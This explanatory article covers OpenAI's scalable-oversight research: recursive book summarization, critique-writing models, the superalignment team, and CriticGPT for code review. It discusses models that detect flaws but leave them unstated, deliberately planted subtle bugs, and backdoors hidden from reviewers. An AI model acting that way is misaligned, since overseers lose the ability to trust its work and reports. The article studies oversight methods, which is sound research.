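# OpenAI's experiments with AI-assisted evaluation as a route to scalable oversight

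## The plan to have AI help people judge AI, and the first test on whole books

Scalable oversight refers to methods of giving AI systems accurate feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate unaided. Between 2021 and 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran a series of experiments on one approach, in which AI helps people judge AI work. Its researchers began with summaries of whole novels, then studied models that point out flaws in summaries and computer code, and later ran experiments in which a small model took the place of the human judge.

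Such methods are needed because of how companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers (people paid to write, compare or rate outputs) pick the better of two outputs from a model. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which output a person would prefer. Further training then pushes the first model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the result depends on what the labelers reward. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI reported that when it trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize text, it asked labelers only to ensure accuracy. They favored summaries that lifted sentences straight from the source, so the model learned to copy.

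Anyone can spot copying by comparing the summary with the text, but finding other faults takes days or requires an expert. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a model that summarizes an entire subfield of science, which a person would need a great deal of time and learning to rate fairly. A developer can use an easier measure, such as how often the words relate to the topic, but a model can score well on it without doing what people wanted. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), stated the objection more broadly in Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said that RLHF relies on people understanding in detail what a system is doing, and he did not expect that to hold once AI did research on a large scale.

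OpenAI's experiments build on three proposals from 2018. In iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a person answers a hard question by handing easier parts of it to copies of a model. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. In debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, two models argue against each other before a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues, people train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, use those assistants to help judge harder tasks, and repeat. Leike said in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that proposals of this kind assume evaluating work is easier than producing it.

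### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI made AI-assisted evaluation part of a company plan. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a new team. Its goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. They meant to first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out the rest. To train this researcher on tasks people find difficult to evaluate, they would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. For tasks nobody could supervise even with help, they hoped to understand and control how a model generalizes from the tasks people could supervise. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. The announcement mentioned promising preliminary experiments but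 reported no results.

The team lasted ten months. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever and Leike announced on May 14, 2024 that they were leaving, and that OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had told the team whether the 20% meant a fifth of the total in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jeffrey Wu, who was first author of the paper on books, had left the company by August, according to Fortune (2024).

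### From a novel to a tree of small tasks

The experiment on books came almost two years before the team was formed. Wu and colleagues chose fiction because they thought it the hardest kind of book to summarize, and because judging such a summary clearly takes a long time. Their labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to write a summary of it. GPT-3, the language model they started from, could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, counting both the text it received and the text it wrote. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) estimates that English needs up to about 1.3 or 1.4 tokens per word, so GPT-3 had room for some 1,500 words.

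Wu and colleagues got around both limits with task decomposition, splitting a task into smaller ones whose answers help a person do or judge the whole. A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins neighboring summaries into longer texts for the model to summarize, and the process repeats until a single summary is left. The researchers called the result a tree. The model receives text from the book only at the tree's leaves, which are at height 0, and works from its own earlier summaries at every greater height.

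For example, a novel of 100,000 words has 135,000 tokens at 1.35 tokens per word. Wu and colleagues aimed for about 600 tokens in a leaf passage, 10 to 13 leaf summaries in a task at height 1, and up to eight summaries in any task above that. With those settings, the tree for this novel is roughly as follows.

| Height | Number of tasks | What the model receives in each | Longest summary allowed |
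|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | about 600 tokens of the novel | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 19 | 11 or 12 summaries, up to 1,536 tokens | 192 tokens |
| 2 | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries, up to 1,344 tokens | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | 3 summaries, up to 1,152 tokens | 384 tokens |

So the model performs 248 small tasks to turn 100,000 words into at most about 280, and nine in ten of those tasks are leaves. A shorter text needs fewer levels. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the model reduced the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* to 72 summaries, then seven, and then a final text of 116 words.

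A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the program also supplies as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as will fit. In a leaf task, the passage and its summary take up about 730 tokens, which leaves about 1,300 for this background, enough for ten summaries at full length or twenty at half length. Late in the example novel, the model therefore works from one passage and summaries covering less than a tenth of the book.

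The tree lets a person who doubts a statement in the final summary trace it down, level by level, to the passage it came from. It also saves labelers time, because someone judging a summary at height 2 reads about a thousand words instead of a stretch of the novel that might have 30,000. This part of the experiment is the closest to recursive reward modeling, because the model's lower summaries serve as the assistant that helps a person evaluate the higher ones.

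### How the model learned

Training went in rounds. The researchers built trees with the best model they had at the time and picked tasks out of them. For some tasks a labeler wrote a summary, a demonstration, and the model learned to imitate it. For others the model wrote two summaries and a labeler chose between them. From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, which gives every summary a number. If summaries A and B receive the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

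1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarizing model to raise

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where y is a summary, π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to writing it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave to it before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β, which sets its weight, was 0.02 in most runs. Wu and colleagues still saw some drift. At one point their model had developed a strong liking for summaries that opened by stating that somebody "reflects".

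Each task was a separate training exercise, so the reward for a leaf summary depended only on the quality of that summary and did not change if the final summary of the book was poor.

Comparing summaries proved a better use of labelers' time than writing them. For a leaf task, a labeler needed about two and a half minutes to read the passage, then four minutes to write a summary (a demonstration) or a minute and a half to compare two. The researchers asked for three comparisons per reading, which let them collect comparisons more than three times as fast as demonstrations. In a side experiment on leaf tasks with a smaller model, 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better summaries than 20,000 demonstrations.

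Wu and colleagues trained the model on the lower levels of the tree first, because a task higher up is worth labeling only when the summaries below it make sense. They began with leaves from the openings of books, then added the first task at height 1 (they called this task and its leaves the "first subtree"). They moved on to the full tree once the early summaries looked good enough.

The researchers estimated that collecting data without the tree would have taken over 50 times more labeler time per data point. In the time they spent on 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, the labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

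### The test on 40 new books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues needed books that were not in GPT-3's training data, so they took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the readers' website Goodreads. Two labelers read each book in full, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The researchers tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and one with 6 billion, and each version wrote three summaries per book.

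OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that over 5% of the summaries from the best large model scored 6, about the average for a summary by a person, and over 15% scored 5. The model wrote three summaries for each of 40 books, so 5% is about six summaries, and its average score was well below the human average. Reinforcement learning made a large difference at 175 billion parameters and a smaller one at 6 billion. On BookSum, a public collection of book summaries, the large model also scored three to four points higher than earlier systems on a measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. Those books may have been in GPT-3's training data, which makes this result weaker evidence than the ratings.

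One low-scoring summary, of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, received a 2. In its first paragraph, a girl named Mo dies in a crash, and in its last, she watches her mother at a wedding. In the novel, Mo survives and her friend dies. The main fault labelers reported was confusion between characters, followed by failure to pick out what was important. All six nonfiction books in the test were among the eleven with the highest average ratings.

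### Errors that nobody could see

The most likely explanation for much of this is that the experiment's rules had labelers judge each summary only against the text the model had received for that task. For a leaf, that text was a passage of the book, so labelers could find mistakes. One level up, it was a set of summaries. Labelers could not tell whether these were true, so a faithful summary of a false statement counted as good.

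Wu and colleagues gave an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance. The model, which had only the passage, wrote that he was asking for her hand in marriage. The labelers' guidelines told them to reward summaries that kept the most important information, and a marriage proposal is important in a novel, so a labeler at the next level would have had good reason to prefer the summary that preserved the mistake. OpenAI's published sample for *Romeo and Juliet* contains an equally large error. In the final summary Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet, but in the play he buys it for himself.

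Errors from every level added up. Whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than any single kind of task inside the tree. Wu and colleagues thought it would help to let labelers and the model go back to the original text whenever the summaries looked contradictory or confusing. They did not try this, because GPT-3 had too little room for the extra text and the labelers' job would have become harder.

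A second result is less encouraging for AI-assisted judging. The model trained only on first subtrees did about as well on whole books as the model trained on full trees. Labels from the opening of a book therefore carried over to the rest, which could reduce the amount of labeling needed. But adding tasks at heights 2 and 3, where labelers relied most on the model's earlier work, brought no improvement. The last full-tree model was even noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons. They had hardly tuned the large model's settings. Labelers agreed less often when the summaries they were given were less coherent, which made the training signal noisier higher up the tree. Leaves made up only about a third of the tasks in this phase of training, far below their share in a real tree. None of these fully accounted for the drop, and the researchers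 could not rule out a bug.

Better labels would not fix every problem, because some of what matters in a book is not in any one part of it. The solution to a mystery may depend on a detail that seemed trivial 200 pages earlier. Resentment between two characters may be the theme of a novel, yet build through remarks too minor to appear in any chapter's summary. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model might learn to choose its own subtasks instead of relying on a fixed way of dividing the text, but they doubted that even this would solve the problem. They left open which tasks are suited to decomposition.

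In the paper, Wu and colleagues concluded modestly that decomposition combined with human feedback "can be a practical approach to scalable oversight" for difficult tasks on long documents. OpenAI made a somewhat larger claim in its post, calling the work the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. The cost figures support the paper's claim, in that people who had not read the books produced labels good enough to train a usable summarizer. But the final test measured the quality of the summaries, using labelers who had read every page. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a labeler who saw only the summaries from the level below would have ranked two summaries of a book in the same order as someone who had read it.

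### Book summaries since then

The technical reason for the tree has largely gone, because several current models accept a million tokens or more. Fu and colleagues put works as long as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, close to half a million words, into a single prompt. Splitting the text is still one technique among several. *NexusSum* (2025), a system in which several language models condense a story in stages, scored higher on BookSum than a rival built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Even the strongest models still introduce false statements when they merge summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) describes a method that supplies source passages during merging, which is close to the remedy that Wu and colleagues had put off.

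Leike expected that breaking work into small pieces might reduce performance. He told Filan that this would matter little for an automated alignment researcher, which needs only to be useful and trustworthy and does not have to compete in a market. That argument fits book summaries poorly, because the tree's losses were often in accuracy, which oversight is supposed to protect.

Models still don't summarize books as people do, even when they can read the whole text. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models gave more weight to endings, whereas labelers in 2021 had complained of too much weight on beginnings. To match each summary sentence to the chapters it describes, the researchers gave a model one chapter at a time, because they feared that a whole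 novel would cause the failures they wanted to study.

Fu and colleagues found that models usually summarized famous books better from the full text than from memory, though for a few works, including *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory were often better. They had the same two models that wrote the summaries, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, compare them, and checked samples by hand for four of the 25 books.

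## Models that point out flaws in summaries

The labelers who judged book summaries often had only the model's own earlier summaries to check against, so they could not catch errors in those earlier summaries. In OpenAI's next experiment, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), researchers including Jeffrey Wu and Jan Leike trained a language model to write critiques, each pointing out a specific flaw in an answer. They showed these critiques to labelers who were checking summaries, to help them find errors.

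This time the texts were short. Labelers wrote questions about more than 2,000 passages from stories, Wikipedia and web articles. Answering each question meant summarizing one aspect of a passage, such as its setting.

### One model, five linked tasks

In the researchers' example, the narrator of a story praises a quiet king who gives no orders and does everything himself. The end of the passage reveals that the king is Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The question is about the story's setting. The model's tasks build on one another.

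| Task | What the model receives besides the passage | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | the question | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom with a good, active king |
| Say whether the answer has flaws | the question and the answer | Yes |
| Write a critique | the question and the answer | The summary leaves out that this is a video game |
| Judge the critique | the question, the answer and the critique | Yes, it is valid and helpful |
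| Revise | the question, the answer and the critique | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |

The model also learned to revise an answer without seeing a critique, so that the researchers could measure how much the critique added.

The model learned every task by imitating labelers' demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Labelers gave these demonstrations in rounds, because they needed the model's answers before they could write critiques, and its critiques before they could judge them. For the two yes-or-no tasks, the researchers used the model's probabilities instead of its one-word reply to score how likely an answer was to have flaws and how likely a critique was to be helpful. Each score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

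The researchers trained a single model on all of these tasks together. If they had used a weaker model as the critic, a missing critique might only have meant that the critic was less capable than the model that wrote the answer. With joint training, the model should be able to detect any flaw when it criticizes that it can detect when it answers. If it still does not mention the flaw, it probably has trouble putting it into words.

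### What the critiques did for labelers

The main experiment used three summaries for each question. The researchers' best model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six other labelers then each saw one of the summaries, with or without help, and listed as many different flaws as they could, with no time limit.

Labelers in the assisted group saw up to eight critiques from the best model, with duplicates removed and the ones it scored as most helpful listed first. They could click to adopt a critique and then edit it. The control group had to find flaws without help. The researchers used passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,800 words, longer than those used in training, because they wanted the help to have a larger effect.

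Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws, without taking much longer. On the model's own summaries, they found a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for the control group, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the most common complaint was that a summary had left something out. The numbers of serious flaws and inaccuracies also rose, but by less.

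The model's help partly replaced the labelers' own searching. For every 100 flaws the control group found unaided, the labelers with help found about 150, roughly 100 from the model and 50 on their own. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted from the model.

People who can accept criticism with a click may accept criticism that is wrong. The misleading summaries offered a check on this, because their writers knew which flaw they had planted. Labelers found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. (The paper's introduction calls this 50% more often, but the increase is two thirds.) The writers also judged the other critiques of their summaries, and found 73% of those from the control group and 71% of those from labelers with help to be valid, so the quality of the critiques hardly changed. But labelers with help submitted more critiques, and the number of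 valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

This result is the paper's best evidence that critiques help people catch errors they would otherwise miss, but it is modest. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the flaws that the writers had planted. Most of the gain in valid critiques came from these planted flaws. Valid critiques that the writers had not thought of rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, which is within the margin of error.

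Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that the task was easy. People need at most about ten minutes for it and already do it well, so help could make little difference, and a good result might not carry over to harder work. The model had also learned from the same pool of labelers it later assisted, so it was unlikely to raise an objection that none of them would have thought of. Part of its effect may have been to make them more careful.

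Another limit is that the labelers listed flaws, whereas RLHF needs people to choose the better of two outputs. The researchers first tried an experiment with comparisons but found it harder to work with. They switched to listing flaws because they expected that task to make the effect of the model's help easiest to measure. Labelers who list more flaws, most of them minor, will not necessarily choose better between two summaries.

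OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) called the work a proof of concept. The company's long-term aim was to build assistants that people could trust with "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", leaving people to state their preferences. The next step was to try a harder task with clearer right answers, and OpenAI later chose computer code.

### Larger models as critics and editors

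The researchers repeated the training with five models of different ability. Larger models wrote better summaries, which made flaws harder to find. Fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries had no flaws that labelers could find, compared with more than 30% of the best model's. Larger models therefore had a harder task when critiquing their own summaries, but they still wrote helpful critiques of the flawed ones more often than smaller models did. The best model's critiques were substantially less helpful than those written by people.

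Saunders and colleagues did not assume that this trend always holds. They repeated the test on four artificial tasks whose answers a program can check: adding six-digit numbers, solving logic puzzles, alphabetizing words, and answering sets of reading-comprehension questions. The trend on these tasks was similar but less consistent. They also did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to write answers whose flaws are harder to explain.

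Larger models were also better at revising their summaries. Their revisions beat the originals, while the smallest models gained little or nothing from revising. Critiques helped only when the model wrote several and kept the one it scored as most helpful, which takes extra computing power. With the same computing power, the model could instead write eight revisions without any critique and keep the one it scored as least likely to have flaws, and the results were possibly better. The main argument for critiques is therefore that people can read them and check them against the text.

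### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic is of limited use if it can tell that an answer is bad but does not say why. To check for this problem, Saunders and colleagues compared a single model's ability to generate answers, discriminate between good and poor ones, and critique them. These abilities are hard to put on one scale, so the researchers measured how much each one improves the model's final answers.

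1. For generation, the model writes one answer, and its average quality is the starting point.
2. For discrimination, the model writes two answers to the same question and keeps the one that it scores as less likely to have flaws.
3. For critique, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept.

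Suppose a model gets 60% of addition problems right on the first try. If two tries are independent, both fail 16% of the time, so a perfect judge choosing between them would reach 84%. Suppose also that choosing by the model's own yes-or-no scores raises accuracy to 78%, while choosing with the help of its critiques raises it to 70%. Discrimination then adds 18 points and critiques add 10, which leaves an 8-point gap between critique and discrimination. In the cases that make up this gap, the model could tell that the wrong answer was worse but gave no reason that a person could confirm.

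In the real experiments, both discrimination and critique improved on a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. Discrimination did better than critique on summaries and logic puzzles, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. Critique can do better because the model may raise an objection it has little confidence in, and the person (or the checking program) rejects it if it is wrong. The model gets no such correction when it relies on its own scores.

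For summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique stayed about the same across model sizes. For most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk as models grew, but for reading comprehension it widened. The researchers concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that they had no clear evidence that critique was catching up with discrimination.

This matters most if training has taught a model to give answers with flaws that people overlook. A critic of equal ability is supposed to point out those flaws. If it detects them but does not mention them, labelers will keep rewarding the flawed answers, and a larger critic will not necessarily do better.

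The measurement cannot show how often this happens, because a model can predict that a summary is poor without finding a flaw in it. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggested that it might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries usually drew complaints. That would widen the gap without any hidden flaw. People also rated the summaries, and the main experiment had shown how much people miss. Some flaws may also be impossible to put into words, in which case no amount of training on critiques would close the gap.

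OpenAI's announcement concluded that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate", and made reducing this gap a priority. Six months later, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike was less worried and described the gap as surprisingly small. His colleagues had since struggled to reproduce the problem cleanly, both in toy tasks and in coding problems built for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink in larger models. The 50% increase in flaws found had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, though he acknowledged that the labelers might not have been very careful.

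### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Leike's optimism depended on the claim behind recursive reward modeling, that evaluation is easier than generation. If that is true, a person evaluating work with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI that produces it. The 2023 superalignment plan depended on the claim being true for alignment research in particular.

He gave examples from many fields. Checking a solution to a logic puzzle takes far less work than finding one. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. His most relevant example was the review of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept them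 77% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement is also a weak test of quality, since reviewers can miss the same flaws. Leike acknowledged that the review process was noisy and that none of his examples proved the claim for alignment research. But he argued that if nobody could evaluate such research, people doing it without AI would also be in trouble, because anyone who solved the problem could not convince others.

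Leike raised some of the best objections in his own post. Buyers can't easily evaluate a nutritional supplement without a laboratory, and that market is full of poor products. Work designed to deceive is even harder to evaluate. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will approve the code. Leike also left open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. If a program might be malicious, the reviewer can't safely run it to see what it does, and Leike thought writing a new program might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

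Saunders and colleagues pointed out that the recursive part of the plan, breaking a hard question into easier ones, does not always work, because the parts can be as hard as the whole. To judge a proposal on climate change, for example, a person may need answers to complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate.

Bowkis and colleagues objected in 2026 that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's judgment is flawed and they miss its errors. Leike had addressed this concern in 2022, saying that people should mistrust the system's work and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. That protects them only if they can tell which work they can evaluate.

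### Researchers and models as judges of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models judge safety research. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

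Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that an experienced researcher would match the label 77% of the time.

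The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The results of the other 18 models were indistinguishable from guessing, including those of Opus 4.6, which wrote the proposals. In Saunders and colleagues' terms, Opus 4.6 could generate research proposals but showed no reliable ability to discriminate between them, at least by these researchers' standards. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

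The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to, and this caused some of Fable 5's errors. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

The comparison also favored people because they could talk to a colleague before choosing a score. When a reader pointed this out in the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators replied that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, far less than a conference reviewer spends on a paper.

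The researchers' low agreement matters at least as much to Leike's claim as the models' scores do. The 77% applies to pairs selected because one researcher was confident and saw a large difference. On an ordinary pair, a researcher working alone agreed with a colleague barely more often than chance. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the labels record opinions about which research is promising, and a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. Baig and colleagues also tested people and models separately, so their results don't show whether a researcher would judge proposals better with the help of a model's critiques, as OpenAI had in mind.

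Models do much better when an experiment can show whether they are right. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and a tendency to flatter users. Public tests exist for these faults, so an agent could try a method, see the score and improve on it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

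This success fits Leike's claim, but it comes from the part of alignment research where evaluation needs little human judgment. Chen and colleagues chose their task for that reason and named scalable oversight as an example of work that is hard to supervise.

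## CriticGPT and the code reviewers that followed it

OpenAI's researchers designed their next critic to review computer code, because people can settle whether a bug is real more easily than whether a summary has left out something important. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's Python code. The researchers also chose code because programmers already used ChatGPT, so its bugs could end up in working software, and because the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI hoped to build would have to write a lot of code. The paper came out in June 2024, a month after OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, which had done the work.

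Saunders and colleagues' critic had only imitated labelers' demonstrations. CriticGPT learned through RLHF, so labelers had to rank model-written critiques. Ranking them well is hard because a labeler who can't find the bug in a program may prefer a confident critique that is wrong, or a well-written one that lists trivial complaints.

### Planting bugs

McAleese and colleagues got around this by having labelers insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then describe each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. In the researchers' example, a function should return a list of n separate empty lists. The labeler replaces `[[] for _ in range(n)]` with `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so a change to one appears in all.

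To make the bugs hard to catch, the researchers gave labelers an existing critic and asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The same labeler then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. Because they knew the bug, they could easily tell which critiques mentioned it. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed any other serious problem, nitpicked, or reported a problem that did not exist. They also gave an overall rating, which the reward model learned to predict before reinforcement learning began.

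The planted bugs seem to have mattered a great deal. Labelers agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, at least in automated tests with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Choosing how much to report

A critique from CriticGPT consists of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also include more nitpicks and invented bugs. The researchers therefore added a search that lets a developer choose this balance without retraining the model.

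The search program first makes the model quote some part of the code and comment on it, and collects four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and has the model continue each of them in four ways, with another quotation and comment. It does this three times, adding eight critiques each time. The total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28 candidates, from which the program picks the one with the highest value of

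reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one candidate critique has a score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another has a score of 1.4 and quotes five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, so the longer one does. In most of the experiments, the bonus was set so that critiques quoted four passages on average.

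One published example shows both the value and the faults of such a critique. The task is to write a function that opens only files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with the characters "/safedir". The path "/safedir_other/passwords.txt" passes this check, although the file is in a different folder. CriticGPT pointed out the problem and recommended a function that compares paths one folder at a time. That path and "/safedir" share only the root folder "/", so a check based on the recommended function would refuse the file.

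CriticGPT also warned about symbolic links, entries in a folder that lead to a file somewhere else. A link inside "/safedir" could lead out of it, and the recommended function would not prevent this on its own, because the code never checks where a link leads. Other comments on the same program were weaker. In one, CriticGPT criticized the function for opening files only for reading and suggested that this might create a vulnerability. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that CriticGPT had overstated the severity of some issues in this program.

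### How the critics compared with people

The researchers tested critics on planted bugs that had been kept out of the critics' training, and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a labeler had caught during ChatGPT's ordinary training. Other labelers then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| Bugs | First critique | Second critique | How often labelers preferred the first |
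|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | CriticGPT | Labeler | over 80% |
| Natural | CriticGPT | Labeler | 62.8% |
| Natural | Labeler with CriticGPT | Labeler | 60.4% |
| Natural | CriticGPT | ChatGPT | 62.7% |

OpenAI used the figure of 63% for two different comparisons. In the paper's abstract it compares CriticGPT with people, and in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), it compares CriticGPT with ChatGPT. Both are correct because the two results happen to be almost equal. The announcement also said that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another labeler preferred their critique in about 60% of comparisons, not that they found more bugs in 60% of cases.

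CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than labelers did. The labelers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues thought the labelers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some also didn't know a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers noted that other people could surely do better, but these labelers came from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

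CriticGPT's smaller lead on natural bugs is probably a better guide to its usefulness than its lead on planted bugs, though neither test was neutral. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs and had learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among them. The test on natural bugs favored people, because a person had already caught every one. Natural bugs were also less severe on average.

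### What a person added to the critic

With CriticGPT's help, labelers wrote much more complete critiques than they did alone, though no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The combined critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but still more than those of people working alone.

The way labelers worked explains much of this. They started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added any. In the experiment on summaries, by contrast, labelers with help had still found about a third of the flaws they reported on their own.

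This division of labor is useful because, at a similar level of completeness, the combined critiques had fewer false claims than the model alone could achieve at any search setting. But the person mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments and seldom added new ones, so a serious bug that CriticGPT left out would usually be missing from the combined critique too. The false-alarm figures also depend on labelers from the same pool, who found it harder to agree on nitpicks than on known bugs. The preference figures show no overall gain from adding a person, since labelers with CriticGPT beat unaided labelers about as often as CriticGPT alone did.

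McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would be best for training. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of labels and training a separate model for each balance, which was too expensive.

### Whether critiques improve ratings

Two further experiments were closer than the critique comparisons to what RLHF needs people to do, which is rate answers. In the first, the researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT's training answers that one labeler had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another labeler reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that labeler agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second labeler gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only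 6% of the time.

The 24% covers only "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers not selected this way. If CriticGPT flagged 200 out of 1,000 such answers, 24% would be 48 answers, or 4.8% of the whole set, which is less than 6%. The result shows that CriticGPT can direct labelers to answers worth checking again, even outside the subject it trained on, but not that labelers with critiques find four times as many bad answers. Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes, because OpenAI acknowledged that problems CriticGPT invented sometimes misled labelers.

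The second experiment had ground truth, because each pair of solutions to a hard programming contest problem contained one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Labelers had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. Some also had a model's critique of each solution, but the critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power for the task, since they had sampled many solutions to get a suitable pair but only one critique of each. They also used an early critic without the search.

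This negative result matters more than its place in an appendix suggests, because the labelers were doing the job they do in RLHF and the researchers could check whether their choices were correct.

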